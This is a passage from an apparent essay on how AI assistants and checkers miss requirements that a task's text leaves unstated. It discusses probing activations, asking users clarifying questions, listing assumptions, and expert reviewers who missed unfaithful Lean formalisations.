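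The first gain is small partly because there was little room for improvement. The larger gain shows that activations can help when the output gives fewer clues. We don't know whether a dropped aspect is more like the first case or the second, because the errors tested were invented codes and wrong facts. A model that confidently answers "eight" to the rope problem may show no sign of doubt in its output, which would make activations more useful. But if the model never represented the knots, its activations won't help either.

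### Asking the user

The user often knows what the text leaves out, so an agent could ask. Agents seldom do, and an agent has to suspect a gap before it can ask about it. It could ask a general question, such as "is there anything else I should know?", without suspecting a gap. But the user would then have to think of the missing aspect, and may have left it out because it seemed too obvious to mention.

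Specific questions have worked better, at least in mathematics. Erdős problem 978 concerns whether infinitely many values of a certain polynomial are not divisible by any prime raised to a certain power. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* tried several times to write this in Lean and found that the question needed extra conditions. One condition rules out cases in which the same prime power divides every value, which makes the answer trivially no. The wording on the website was then changed, and the site's maintainer now regularly clarifies problems for this reason. The contributors could point to particular cases where the original wording failed. Similarly, hints inside a problem helped Swiss pupils when general warnings did not.

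A model could also state its assumptions and let the user confirm them. This works well for assumptions the model has identified. For instance, it can answer that Steve gets eight boards if he can't join the off-cuts and ten if he can. But the list can't include an assumption the model hasn't identified. If a model has left out drivers, it might list the number of seats and the prices, and the user would confirm every item.

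Even people who check for errors miss some omissions. Everyone who reviews submissions to *Formal Conjectures* knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics, yet the audit of 100 early statements found unfaithful ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, eight of the 150 statements that experts had approved were not equivalent to the text. One of the eight came from a problem about two permutations that never move the same element, but the formal statement said that exactly one of them moves each element. This contradicted another condition in the problem, so no permutations could satisfy both and the theorem was vacuously true. Trainee teachers in Flanders did much worse when they marked pupils' answers to word problems.

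A user who has to carry out a plan may notice more than these reviewers, who were comparing texts or marking answers. A coach organiser who reads "this plan needs eight drivers" will probably remember that only five are available, even if a list of constraints would not have reminded them. DeFranco and Curcio's experiment with telephone orders for minivans suggests the same.

Researchers could test this by giving some users a list of the assistant's assumptions and others a list of what the plan would require them to do. Half the plans should be sound, so that the results show whether listing the requirements helps users find omissions or only makes them object more often.

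### One text, two right answers

Suppose two customers send an assistant the same message, asking how many 1 m boards they can get from four 2.5 m planks. The right answer is ten for the first customer, who intends to join the off-cuts with battens, and eight for the second, who needs unbroken boards. A checker that sees only the message and the answer "ten" must give both customers the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them, however capable it is and however carefully it compares the clauses.

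General knowledge can help a checker notice some requirements that the text leaves out. Most people who span a distance with pieces of rope have to tie them together, so a checker can reasonably expect an allowance for knots even if the text doesn't mention any. It is then relying on what usually happens rather than comparing the answer with the text. If the checker is a language model with similar training to the one it checks, it may overlook the same things. If it applies the usual requirement too rigidly, it will tell somebody who only wants to lay the pieces end to end to buy more rope than they need. The assistant has to ask or look to find out whether the person needs to tie the pieces together.
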